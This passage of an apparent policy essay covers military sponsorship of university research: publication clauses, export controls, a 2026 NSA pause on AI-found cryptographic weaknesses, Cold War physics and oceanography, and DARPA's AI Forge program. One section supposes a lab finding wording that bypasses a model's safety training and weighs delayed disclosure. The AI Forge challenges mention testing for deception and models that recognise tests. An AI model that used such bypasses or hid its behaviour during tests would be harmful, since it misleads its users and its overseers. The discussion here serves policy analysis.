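A standard clause in Pentagon contracts forbids contractors to release unclassified information about their work without a contracting officer's written permission. The clause doesn't apply if the officer has determined in writing that the work is fundamental research, so a university needs to get that determination before it signs. The National Academies report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists prepublication review clauses among the causes of conflict between academic cryptographers and the government.

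A project may also involve controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the agency supplies or the contract says the researchers will produce. Under a Pentagon rule that took effect in November 2025, contractors that handle CUI generally have to meet 110 security requirements, and some need an outside assessor to certify them every three years. Main contractors must pass the requirements on to relevant subcontractors. COGR warned that these rules could make it harder to distinguish fundamental research from controlled research.

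Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. If a professor explains controlled technical data to a foreign student in Boston, the law can treat the conversation as an export to the student's country. The 1996 National Academies committee noted that officials have used this reasoning to restrict talks at open scientific meetings in the United States.

A sponsor may exclude citizens of particular countries, or everyone who isn't a US citizen or permanent resident, from taking part. The Pentagon also reviews researchers' links to institutions on its Section 1286 list, which names foreign organizations it considers a security risk.

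A university that accepts one of these terms can become subject to others, because the export rules exempt fundamental research only if the researchers are free to publish it. The research stays exempt if the sponsor can only briefly review a paper to remove the sponsor's confidential data or protect a patent, but not if the sponsor can forbid publication.

Suppose a lab agrees to study how easily an attacker could fool the image-recognition software on a drone. This is applied research on campus, so Pentagon policy presumes that it is fundamental. But the money comes through a company whose standard subcontract includes the approval clause, and the university signs because the professor wants to start in September. The university can no longer say that it is free to publish, so it loses the export exemption. Its research office now has to check whether any of the technical data is on a control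 list. If some of it is, an Iranian doctoral student on the team needs a government license to see it. The license may take months or never come, so the professor moves the student to another project, even though no one has classified anything and probably no one set out to exclude the student.

Losing the exemption doesn't automatically make a project subject to export licenses, since much AI research involves nothing on the control lists. Many research offices routinely ask to be exempted from the approval clause, but they don't always succeed. In 2025 several universities told COGR about a new term in awards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, that required them to comply with future executive orders. A few tried to negotiate and failed. The term didn't concern publication, but the failed negotiations suggest that universities have less bargaining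 power than MIT had with the NSF in 1981.

### Minnesota's restricted projects

The University of Minnesota has accepted such restrictions more often in recent years. Its policy favors open research but allows exceptions when a sponsor requires them. From 2010 to 2019 the university approved at most one restricted project a year, and in several years none, according to the Minnesota Daily, the student newspaper, which requested the data. Over the roughly five years to November 2025 it approved an average of five a year.

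In a presentation to a faculty committee, the university attributed the rise to researchers' interests and needs and to the spread of federal limits on publication and foreign participation. Both explanations are plausible, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. The figures also include projects for private companies that want to protect trade secrets. Five a year is a tiny share of the research at a university the size of Minnesota, so most of its defense-funded work is probably open.

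Minnesota also made exceptions easier to get. In 2023 a task force planning a national security research institute complained that the faculty committee reviewing requests might lack the expertise to judge them, and that the uncertainty put researchers off applying. The university canceled the institute's launch but changed the policy in July 2025. There are now three tiers:

| Restriction | Who approves an exception |
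|---|---|
| No participants from certain countries of concern | The associate vice president for research |
| Possible limits on anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident | The vice president for research |
| A categorical ban on publication or on non-US participants | The vice president, after full committee review |

The new tiers can't have caused a rise that began in 2020, though they may add to it. Under the tiers, professors and students outside the administration no longer review most kinds of exception. Even the full review may not involve many students. In October 2025 both student seats on the openness subcommittee were vacant, according to the University of Minnesota Senate Research Committee's *Minutes of the Meeting* (2025).

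Students have the most to lose from restricted research. The task force acknowledged that such work could limit what graduate students include in their theses and leave foreign students with fewer opportunities. Perry Leo, who heads the aerospace engineering department, told the Minnesota Daily that defense money had paid for good basic research in the department but that doctoral students should publish in the open literature. Richard McGehee, a mathematician, said that secret research has no place on a campus. McGehee had resigned as department chair in 1990 after refusing to sign off on a proposed center with the Army. By McGehee's account, the university held an emergency meeting and changed its policy so that it no longer needed the signature.

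### The NSA's request of 2026

In 2026 the NSA again tried to limit what researchers could find out and publish about cryptography, this time because of AI. In July the AI company Anthropic had published two attacks that its researchers found with one of its models. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

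Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies reported them to the government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. According to two anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused the work at the NSA's request. VandeHei was less sure that all three had.

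In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) did not mention a pause. They said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

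The cryptographer and MIT professor Shafi Goldwasser had responded to the news a day earlier with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so her interest in the field is commercial as well as scholarly. She accepted that researchers should be careful about disclosing flaws in systems people rely on, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she opposed slowing the research itself, since nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the same argument in their statement, even though both had reportedly stopped some of their own research.

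The NSA was also considering rules that go well beyond the 1981 scheme. According to Geo News, the agency might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and ask to see any significant findings first. The 1981 reviewers saw finished papers and could only give advice, while a pause stops researchers from making the discovery. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work, which is close to what Davida feared. It isn't clear whether the rules would be binding or apply to universities.

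OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to take charge of such decisions because it has a strong interest in encryption. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the same research, a concern relevant to the Corson panel's fourth test. One of the Reuters sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If those estimates are right, secrecy may give people a few more months to repair systems, but it probably can't keep a discovery from a rival for years.

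### Safety findings that would help an attacker

A university lab could face a similar choice. Suppose its researchers find a way of wording requests that bypasses the safety training of a widely used language model, including one the Pentagon uses. If they publish the method at once, anyone can use it before the model's developer has a fix. Computer security researchers often handle this by telling the software's maker first and publishing after a set period, commonly 90 days. The case for doing the same here is strong, whoever pays for the research. Refusing any delay would put users at risk for little gain in independence, since waiting a few months doesn't change what the lab found.

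A lab and a defense sponsor could reasonably borrow terms from the 1981 scheme. The sponsor would see the paper when the journal did, give reasons for any delay it wanted and leave the final decision to the author. The two sides could add the Corson panel's 60-day limit, which would fit within the 90 days that Stanford's openness rule allows. A program such as AI Forge could write terms like these into its awards.

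But AI safety research lacks some of the conditions that helped the scheme work. Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusual because it had only a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year, a technically expert agency and few problem papers. AI safety is a much larger field. VandeHei thinks the NSA has the skill to test leading models, so expertise may be less of an obstacle. The number of problem papers is a bigger obstacle. The NSA objected to 2 of about 46 cryptography papers, but a sponsor could object to almost any evaluation that finds a serious flaw, because an attacker could make some use of almost any serious flaw.

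Repairs are also harder to predict. A company can often change a model on its own servers within weeks, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and some weaknesses have no known fix. A sponsor allowed to hold a paper "until the problem is solved" could therefore hold it forever. A fixed end date, extended only for a stated reason, avoids this.

Researchers may be able to publish part of a finding earlier. They could report that a model failed a test, and how often, but withhold the exact wording that made it fail. This would warn soldiers and other users without revealing how to cause the failure. Outsiders couldn't fully check the result until the method was published, so the lab might share the method in confidence with a second team that doesn't depend on the same sponsor.

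The sponsor may also have mixed motives for requesting a delay. If the Pentagon has already bought the model, delaying publication may protect the people who chose it as well as the people who use it, and the officials requesting the delay may not distinguish between these aims themselves. An appeals committee like the study group's would help, because the NSA appointed only two of its five members. For an AI evaluation, the other three would need enough access to the system to judge whether publication would help an attacker.

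## What military money did to physics, oceanography and AI as fields

A sponsor can choose the questions a research field studies even if the field publishes everything it finds. The openness rules that universities adopted from 1967 on do little to prevent this, because they deal with what happens to the results. Historians have looked for this influence mainly in physics and oceanography, which depended almost entirely on American defense agencies for funding for years after the Second World War. The evidence from those fields is better than any available for AI, partly because the funding later declined and scientists had to find other work.

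### Did the military redirect physics?

The historian Paul Forman argued in a 1987 article, *Behind quantum electronics*, that military money changed physics as a field. US funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in about 15 years from the eve of World War II, according to Kaiser (2020), an MIT lecture on Forman's figures. Defense-related agencies supplied 96% of it in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though Congress had created the NSF in between as a civilian alternative. These figures count the Atomic Energy Commission as a defense agency. It was formally civilian and paid for particle accelerators with no obvious military use, but it also ran the nuclear weapons program.

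Forman then looked at what physicists did with the money, concentrating on quantum electronics, which uses the behavior of atoms and molecules to produce and control radiation. The field produced the laser and its microwave forerunner, the maser. The military wanted better radar, communications and clocks, and Forman argued that this drew physicists toward devices and techniques. The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy, also helped organize the field. According to Physics Today, it asked Charles Townes, the maser's inventor, to arrange a conference, which met in 1959 under the title "Quantum Electronics."

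Finally, Forman argued that physicists enjoyed only "the illusion of autonomy," a phrase Wang quotes in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*. In Forman's view, they thought they were following their curiosity, but the military had helped decide what they were curious about. This is hard to test, because a physicist under the illusion would sincerely deny it.

Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, replied in 1990 with *Cold war and hot physics*. He agreed that defense-related agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but he described physics as flourishing and diversifying under them, with particle physics growing alongside the branches of electronics that the military could use. By Wang's account, Kevles also thought that most physicists were happy to contribute to national security, especially once the Korean War had begun. If so, nobody had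 tricked them into abandoning their own aims, since some of those aims were military.

Kevles also objected, more basically, that Forman couldn't say military money distorted physics without knowing what undistorted physics would have looked like. No such physics existed, because someone always funds research and every patron has preferences. This is a good argument against the word "distorted," but a weaker one against the claim that the military redirected physics, which only requires a comparison with what another likely sponsor would have funded.

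Later studies have mostly found mixed effects. In 1957 Stanford asked three agencies to fund a two-mile particle accelerator, estimated to cost $78 million, and justified it mainly by its value to high-energy physics. Wang found that the physicists privately preferred the Office of Naval Research as a sponsor because it gave universities more autonomy, while the formally civilian Atomic Energy Commission had a reputation for micromanagement. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) draws on the papers of physicists in quantum electronics, the field Forman used as his example, to show that people who built military devices were also pursuing fundamental questions. By contrast, Physics Today's *Cold War science* (2016) describes research by Benjamin Wilson that traces the whole field of nonlinear optics to hopes of shooting down missiles with lasers.

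*Properties and Phenomena* (Weisel, 2008) compares plasma physics, the study of ionized gases, in the 1960s, when research on fusion power was short of money and success, with the field in the 1970s, when fusion research boomed. In the 1960s, plasma physicists took a broad view of their subject that included stars, space and industry. When fusion funding returned, their idea of basic research narrowed. Fusion research by then aimed mainly to generate electricity, so the change suggests that dependence on one big practical goal can narrow a field even when the goal is civilian.

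Military money probably changed which parts of physics grew fastest, without stopping physicists from asking fundamental questions. It also changed how many physicists there were. Kaiser found that the number of new physics doctorates grew twice as fast after the war as the number in all fields combined, and later fell much more sharply. A sponsor can shape a field for decades without directing any projects, because people trained in a specialty tend to keep working in or near it.

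### The Navy and the ocean

Before World War II, American oceanography was small, poor and mostly confined to shallow coastal water. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, says the Office of Naval Research was the field's only patron, or at least by far its largest, for several decades after the war. The historian Naomi Oreskes studied the effects of this funding in her 2021 book *Science on a Mission*.

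According to Oreskes, the Navy wanted to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones, so it paid for work on underwater sound, ocean temperature and the shape of the seafloor. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* quotes her saying that the Navy "did not care why there were ridges and escarpments" and only needed to know where they were. But what scientists learned went well beyond the Navy's purpose. Detailed maps of those ridges helped them develop the theory of plate tectonics, which holds that the Earth's outer layer consists of moving plates.

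Sonar also led to a discovery about deep ocean currents. The thermocline, a layer between the warm surface water and the cold deep ocean where temperature drops quickly, interferes with sonar. To explain why the layer persists, oceanographers had to work out how differences in density, together with the Earth's rotation, drive these currents. The Navy's problem drew their attention to a subject that hardly anyone else was studying.

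Oreskes's complaint is that Navy funding left subjects unstudied, above all marine life. Nobody in this dispute thinks the money made the maps wrong. (The best evidence on sponsors and misleading results comes from drug trials.) In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using *Alvin*, a crewed submersible that the Navy had funded, to look for giant squid. The Navy had other priorities, and *Alvin* spent its early years on salvage, acoustics and other naval work. Japanese scientists took the first underwater pictures of a live giant squid in 2004. After other agencies began to fund *Alvin*, researchers used it to discover communities of animals living around hot vents on the deep seafloor.

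As Navy money shrank, oceanographers proposed to track climate change by sending pulses of sound across the ocean, since sound travels faster through warmer water. Marine biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might harm whales and other mammals. Because oceanography had neglected biology, the oceanographers had little evidence to answer them, even though their field had studied underwater sound for half a century. Watkins and Ohnesorge, in *Science on a Mission*, a review with the same title as the book, note that this neglect also discouraged research into harm from the Navy's own equipment.

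Navy secrecy held back the debate over plate tectonics and slowed the theory's acceptance, though it is hard to say by how much. The Navy had funded much of the evidence for the theory, but it classified much of the seafloor data, and only US citizens could get clearances. The scientists who had the best evidence therefore couldn't discuss it with most of their colleagues. Some got around this by publishing lower-resolution maps that showed only the overall shape of the seafloor.

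Oreskes also found that scientists' own accounts of their motives were unreliable. Oceanographers used to joke about painting their projects blue, meaning that they dressed up pure science as useful to the Navy. She argues that they more often did the reverse, later presenting military projects as pure science. The Navy wanted *Alvin* for underwater warfare and salvage, and oceanographers at first showed no interest in it, though most histories say that scientists wanted it to look for vents. Oreskes suggests that some oceanographers needed to look trustworthy, some were deceiving themselves, and some shared the Navy's anti-communism so fully that its priorities seemed natural. If she is right, asking researchers to declare their motives will reveal little about a sponsor's influence.

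Kevles's objection applies here too. Without the Navy, there might have been no *Alvin* to search for squid, and American oceanographers might still have been working in shallow water. But the squid case is a fairly good comparison because the vessel existed, a scientist had a proposal ready, and the sponsor's priorities determined what happened next. The vent discoveries are better evidence because they came after the sponsors changed.

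### The Pentagon's part in building AI

The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, but the military was also an early funder. The Navy supported the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), became the main sponsor of the leading AI laboratories, including those at MIT and Stanford. ARPA gave a few laboratories large, long-running grants and let their directors choose many of the projects. In 1991, MIT's AI laboratory still got most of its money from the Pentagon.

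DARPA later became more demanding and had competing teams in speech and language research test their systems on the same data and compare scores. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) cites earlier work by Gururaja and others, which found that this move from patient funding to benchmarks changed the culture of language research. AI researchers now widely use shared benchmarks, including in safety evaluations. Benchmarks make progress easier to check, but they also draw researchers toward problems that produce a score.

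Two later DARPA programs were close to what people now call AI safety research. Explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to make machine-learning systems give reasons that their users could understand. Its managers reported in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning and colleagues, 2021) that people preferred systems that explained themselves, but that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough, and could worsen it if they took too much effort to interpret. The teams published in ordinary journals and conferences, and DARPA put a collection of their software online.

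The second program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, began in 2019 and dealt with inputs designed to fool AI systems, such as a printed patch that stops software from recognizing the object behind it. Its participants publicly released a testbed, a set of photographs of such patches, and a library of attacks and defenses.

Some military money reached research on language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) showed where a model stores certain facts and how to change them. It acknowledged support from two DARPA programs, including Explainable AI, and from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Work like this is hard to distinguish from research a civilian sponsor would want.

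Researchers in both programs seem to have been largely free to publish, but DARPA chose the problems. Explainable AI had two test cases, both about people who use AI: an analyst sorting through large amounts of data and an operator deciding how far to rely on an autonomous machine. A civilian agency might have started with someone who has lost a loan or a welfare payment because of an algorithm and needs an explanation to appeal.

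### What the Pentagon asks researchers for

Widder and colleagues looked for this kind of steering in the Pentagon's calls for research proposals. They downloaded 46,175 solicitations from the US government's grants website, covering late 2007 to late 2023. Of these, 9,292 came from the Pentagon, and they kept the 7,187 that were PDF files.

The researchers built a searchable database of these documents, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to find programs that recur every year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. They did not put each document in a category and count the totals, as is usual in coding. The documents they chose to read closely included three long-running series that the Pentagon labels basic research, and calls from a search for "AI" among DARPA's solicitations, which returned 101 results.

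Calls for basic research often include a military purpose. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, one of the Pentagon's most open-ended programs, is for "ambitious 'blue sky' research," but the research is meant to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for basic research at historically Black colleges gives "field artillery targeting" as a possible use for work on laser sensing. A professor can write a proposal without mentioning artillery, but knows what the reviewers may be looking for. Stanford students who studied Pentagon contracts around 1970 noticed a similar pattern.

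The clearest sign of a changing agenda is the Bush fellowship's neuroscience topic. In 2016 it included devices connecting brains to machines, to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years most of the topic concerned AI. Researchers were to study the brain for ideas that would improve AI, and the devices were to connect soldiers to AI systems. A neuroscientist who applied every year would have had a reason to move away from medicine, though the study doesn't show that anyone did.

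Many funding calls also follow a pattern that Widder and colleagues named "one small problem." The call praises a technology but says it fails under realistic conditions, then asks for research to fix it. In AI, the problem is often safety. A 2020 call said that tiny changes to an input easily defeat deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most modern AI. A 2022 DARPA call described trust as essential to the military's success in adopting autonomous systems.

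This funding lets safety researchers work on real problems. It also defines a safety problem as whatever stands in the way of using the system. A lab funded on these terms can study how to make a targeting aid more reliable, but will probably find it harder to get money to study whether the military should use one at all, or what it does to the people targeted. That would resemble the Navy's lack of interest in what its sonar did to whales.

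The study has several limits, some of which its authors acknowledge:

- Solicitations show what an agency hopes to buy. They don't show which proposals won, what the researchers did or whether they would have done it anyway. The authors say that a study of awards would deepen the work.
- Without counts, a reader can't tell how typical the examples are.
- There is no comparison with civilian sponsors, which also ask applicants to explain how their work will be useful.
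- Influence runs both ways. New techniques appeared in the calls shortly after they had become popular among academics, so the Pentagon was partly following the field. This is why the authors write of "mutual enlistment."

Solicitations also don't show influence that comes through personal contact. *The Pentagon's Quest for Academic Intelligence* (Klare, 2023), a critical account, describes the AI Accelerator that the Air Force set up on MIT's main campus in 2019 with $15 million. Air Force personnel work there on joint projects with professors and students. Researchers choose whether to take part, but a sponsor whose staff work alongside them can affect a research question before anyone has written it down.

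### Unfashionable work

The strongest counterargument is that the military has often paid for open research that companies wouldn't fund. In the 1950s, half of the Office of Naval Research's research money went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities, according to Physics Today. The most important example in AI is neural networks. In the early 1980s, when many AI researchers preferred systems built from explicit rules, Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and James McClelland developed training methods that later became the basis of deep learning. Pyati credits sustained support from the Pentagon, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation for this research, and describes it as driven by curiosity, with no clear military use in mind.

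The Pentagon could also be skeptical when others were enthusiastic. Widder and colleagues found that in 2017 and 2018, when technology companies were investing heavily in deep learning, the Pentagon's calls for proposals cited the method's "crippling fragility," and several excluded proposals that used it. A sponsor that expects an enemy to attack its systems has a reason to pay for guarantees that an ordinary customer might never ask for, which is an advantage for safety research.

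This reply relies on a list of famous successes, which leaves out the topics that never found a sponsor. Neural networks also had civilian support, and the military's patience varied. By about 2020 it was treating deep learning as inevitable in its funding calls. But the example of neural networks still shows the value of having several sponsors with different tastes. AI is better placed in this respect than physics was in 1954, because the Pentagon supplies less than a third of the money for university computer science. The most dependent universities and specialties are more exposed to the kind of narrowing Weisel found in plasma physics.

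### Does defense research crowd out other research?

Economists have asked whether defense research spending displaces other research or stimulates it. They usually measure what companies do, so their results apply only indirectly to universities.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) used data on industries in many wealthy countries and on French firms, and found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by roughly 5 to 6%. Public and private research may also rise together because governments favor industries that are already growing. To account for this, the three economists relied on changes in defense research budgets, which tend to follow wars and politics more than the prospects of a particular industry.

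Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) found in American wage data that when the government spends more on research, part of the money goes into higher pay for existing researchers. This happens because most research spending pays salaries and training more scientists takes years. The effect was especially strong for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defense. Higher pay also means that other employers can afford less research. Goolsbee estimated that studies that ignore this effect overstate the benefits of public research spending by 30 to 50%.

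These findings are compatible, because defense money can increase total research in an industry while taking scarce people away from other work. AI safety probably faces that shortage, since relatively few people can do the research and companies already compete for them. If a defense program hires five experienced evaluators, other projects are likely to lose them for a few years, though the program may also train students who would not otherwise have entered the field.

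Unlike the two studies above, *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), by Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, looks at who chooses the questions. It examines an Air Force program for small companies. In the program's traditional competitions, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted. In its open competitions, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. The paper compares companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to attract venture capital and to produce patents. Winning a traditional one had neither effect, but made the company more likely to win further awards from the same program.

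The result suggests that a military sponsor can get more from researchers by specifying less, which matters for a program such as AI Forge that gives them a list of challenges. It also suggests that narrowly specified topics can leave researchers dependent on the sponsor. However, the result comes from small companies rather than university labs, and venture capital is a poor measure of good science.

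## AI Forge: a defense program that pays for AI safety research

On June 1, 2026, DARPA and the NSF announced AI Forge, a program that pays university researchers to work on AI safety problems that matter to the military and the intelligence agencies. The two agencies developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests commercial AI models. DARPA's earlier programs on explanation and robustness funded similar research, but AI Forge also brings in AI companies and is open to universities across the United States. By late August, 129 institutions were taking part, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the program's website.

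### Who chose the questions

The idea comes from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability (making AI systems understandable to people), control (making them reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping them working under attack).

In January 2026 the organizers held a workshop to decide what the program should study. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for applicants, lists the participants as eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other government representatives. They reached a consensus on the research challenges, and the organizers also consulted the action plan's authors. The guide doesn't name the companies or mention any university researchers at the workshop. If none attended, AI companies and the government agencies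 that use AI set the research questions, and universities joined five months later to work on them.

In its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA says the program is needed because companies neglect these problems, which lack immediate commercial uses. This reason is convincing for some of the work. A company that sells a chatbot may never need it to run on old military equipment, or to keep data at different classification levels apart. It is less convincing for interpretability and control in general, since AI companies already do a lot of research on both for their own models.

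GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors of AI Forge, and all except the NSF and CAISI are defense or intelligence bodies. The NSF is a civilian agency, but it presented the program in national security terms. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads its technology directorate, said AI Forge would connect companies and universities with "the use cases surfaced by the intelligence community."

CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the Trump administration announced plans to make it industry's main government contact for testing AI, according to its parent agency, NIST (2025). By late 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, which probably explains the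 new name.

The center makes voluntary agreements with AI companies and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also works with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists these duties, along with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The center's recent work includes assessments of Chinese models and a joint exercise with its British counterpart, according to NIST. AI Forge's partner therefore has experience in evaluation, but it also promotes the industry it evaluates, so readers outside the United States may trust it less.

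### The 15 challenges

The first agenda had five challenges in each area. For interpretability, DARPA wanted explanations that a system's operators can act on, ways to trace failures that appear only after many steps, and ways to check scientific results from AI systems with more knowledge than human experts. The control challenges included getting a system to recognize when it is unsure and ask for help, keeping it within set limits, and correcting it while it runs. The robustness challenges dealt with enemies who corrupt training data, learn a system's weaknesses by probing it, or take over some of the AI systems in a cooperating group.

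Many of these would fit easily into a civilian program. One control challenge is to develop evaluations that look for deception and estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures. Today's tests don't reliably predict how AI systems will behave in use, partly because capable systems can learn to recognize a test. A researcher worried about AI in hospitals or power grids could want the same evaluations.

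The military purpose matters more in the program's details. Two of the control challenges call for safeguards that don't degrade the performance or effectiveness of the mission. This is a reasonable engineering goal, since soldiers will switch off a safeguard that makes a system useless. But it also discourages researchers from proposing that a system do less.

One of the robustness challenges concerns systems that keep learning from new data after the military deploys them, which gives an enemy a continuing chance to corrupt them. In its guide, DARPA takes the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make it secure. A team could still find that nobody can secure such a system well enough, but DARPA has already answered another safety question, which is whether the military should use one at all. This is more direct evidence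 of steering than Widder and colleagues found in most of the Pentagon's funding calls, where a reader has to infer which questions the sponsor would rather not ask.

DARPA planned to revise the agenda every six months, and by late November the second version had nine challenges in four areas, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The new area, AI assurance, covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The second version also adds the control of AI systems that carry out research by themselves. Continual learning no longer has its own heading.

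Revising the list often helps the program keep up with a fast-moving field, but it is harder on students. A doctorate in computer science often takes five years or more, so the list could change about ten times before a student finishes. A student whose topic is removed from the list may have to change topics or find another sponsor.

### From abstract to demonstration

AI Forge calls its funded projects "Project Ventures." Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the program, and a Governing Council selects the projects. Suppose a professor wants to develop better ways of predicting how an AI system will fail. The project would go through these steps:

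1. The university applies to join the AI Forge forum, and the forum's staff review the application. It doesn't need an existing federal contract, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*.
2. Riverside Research sends the solicitation, with that cycle's challenges, to the forum's members.
3. The university submits a five-page abstract on one challenge, with a letter of endorsement from its administration. It can submit only one abstract per cycle, so the professor may first have to compete with colleagues.
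4. Riverside Research passes the abstract to the Governing Council, which decides whom to invite to Pitch Day.
5. The professor or a co-leader presents the project, usually at the university's expense. Any foreign participants need DARPA's approval before this stage.
6. The council chooses the winners. Riverside Research tells them and negotiates a subcontract with each university.
7. The team works for 12 months. Changes to the team after the award need approval.
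8. The team demonstrates its results to the council.

The council therefore decides which projects to fund and is also the audience for their results. Riverside Research has no stated vote on the winners, but it negotiates the subcontracts, so any dispute over the right to publish would start in those negotiations. The university decides which of its researchers can compete, so its administration has more influence than it does over an ordinary grant application.

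If two abstracts arrive from the same university, Riverside Research considers only the first one that meets the requirements. This keeps the workload down and probably helps smaller universities, since a large computer science department can't submit 20 proposals. But an administration choosing a single entry has a reason to pick the project that best fits the sponsors' wishes, so a more unusual idea may never reach the council.

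Universities had already been through a similar process in June, when DARPA asked about their capabilities. The University of Colorado Boulder's research office collected short statements from researchers and combined them into a single response (CU Boulder, *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, 2026). DARPA did not accept responses from individual faculty members. It later described the nearly 130 responses as a "nationwide academic mobilization," which overstates what they show, because responding committed a university to nothing and a research office could respond without asking whether its faculty supported the program.

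The list of participants has the same limitation. It includes Harvard and MIT, both of which have strict rules on open research. Stanford is not on the late-August list, but it may have missed a deadline or planned to join later, so its absence isn't evidence that it refused.

### The terms

The first-cycle terms differ somewhat from those in DARPA's June request, *AI Forge Program* (2026). The first-cycle column below comes from GovSignals' answers to applicants' questions.

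| Term | June request | First cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Size of award | $750,000 to $3 million or higher | At most $1.5 million, including overhead |
| Length | Up to one year | 12 months |
| Leadership | Key researchers expected to be US citizens or permanent residents | Project leaders and co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents |
| Other foreign researchers | No separate terms | May take part in other roles after screening |
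| Sharing results | Among forum participants, preferably with an open-source license | Permissive open-source license for what the project delivers |
| Openness | Fundamental research, but with questions about capacity for CUI and classified work | Fundamental research, with basic protection for nonpublic contract information |

The project leader must spend at least 20% of their time on the work. Computing costs are separate from the main budget estimate and have no fixed ceiling, but teams must justify their requests. UARCs, national laboratories and federally funded defense laboratories can't take part, so the money goes to ordinary university departments and military academies. Much of the Pentagon's other university money goes to separate laboratories.

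The rules on foreign researchers are looser than DARPA first suggested. Someone on a work visa can be a technical lead, for example, but not a project leader. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must still go through screening, which requires a written justification, a completed DARPA form and two identity documents. A professor may find it simpler to build a team of citizens, especially when the deadline is near.

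DARPA has not publicly explained the limit on leaders. Its reasons may include security and recruitment. In a separate program for early-career professors, DARPA (2026) offered up to $350,000 extra to fund a graduate student who is a "U.S. person," and linked the offer to its interest in more "available, clearable personnel." Training people who could later get a security clearance is a legitimate aim for a defense agency. But if AI Forge has the same aim, it will affect who becomes an AI safety researcher as well as what they study.

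The June questions about secrecy are harder to interpret. DARPA asked universities whether they could handle CUI and whether they could support classified research. It also asked whether they had signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days. Those that hadn't were asked to describe what slowed them down, with intellectual property rights and publication restrictions given as examples.

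These questions could help universities, because DARPA might drop a restriction to start projects sooner if enough universities name it as a cause of delay. The questions could also help the organizers find universities that object less, since a university that reads every publication clause carefully will look slower than one that signs a standard form. The first cycle is for fundamental research, but a list of universities with secure facilities would be useful if the sponsors later wanted to continue a successful project in secret. There is no public evidence that they plan to.

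### What the organizers have not made public

As of early December 2026, several of the facts that matter most for independence are not public. Riverside Research gives the solicitation to forum members, but there is no public copy. The publication clause in its subcontracts and the names of the Governing Council's members are not public either, and the results of the first cycle have not been announced. GovSignals showed no active projects in late August, after the first cycle had closed.

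The missing awards may be due to a delay in signing subcontracts. The missing publication clause is a bigger problem, because outsiders can't tell whether a university has given anyone the right to review its work before publication. Forum members may already know, but that doesn't help a journalist or a foreign government deciding how far to trust an AI Forge result.

If AI companies sit on the council, a company might help choose the team that evaluates its own model. DARPA describes the forum as a body of industry, university and government participants that will "identify, fund, and manage" research, which suggests that companies could have a say in which projects get money. A council made up only of government officials would avoid that conflict, though some of the officials may work for agencies that have already bought the model being evaluated.

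### The case for joining

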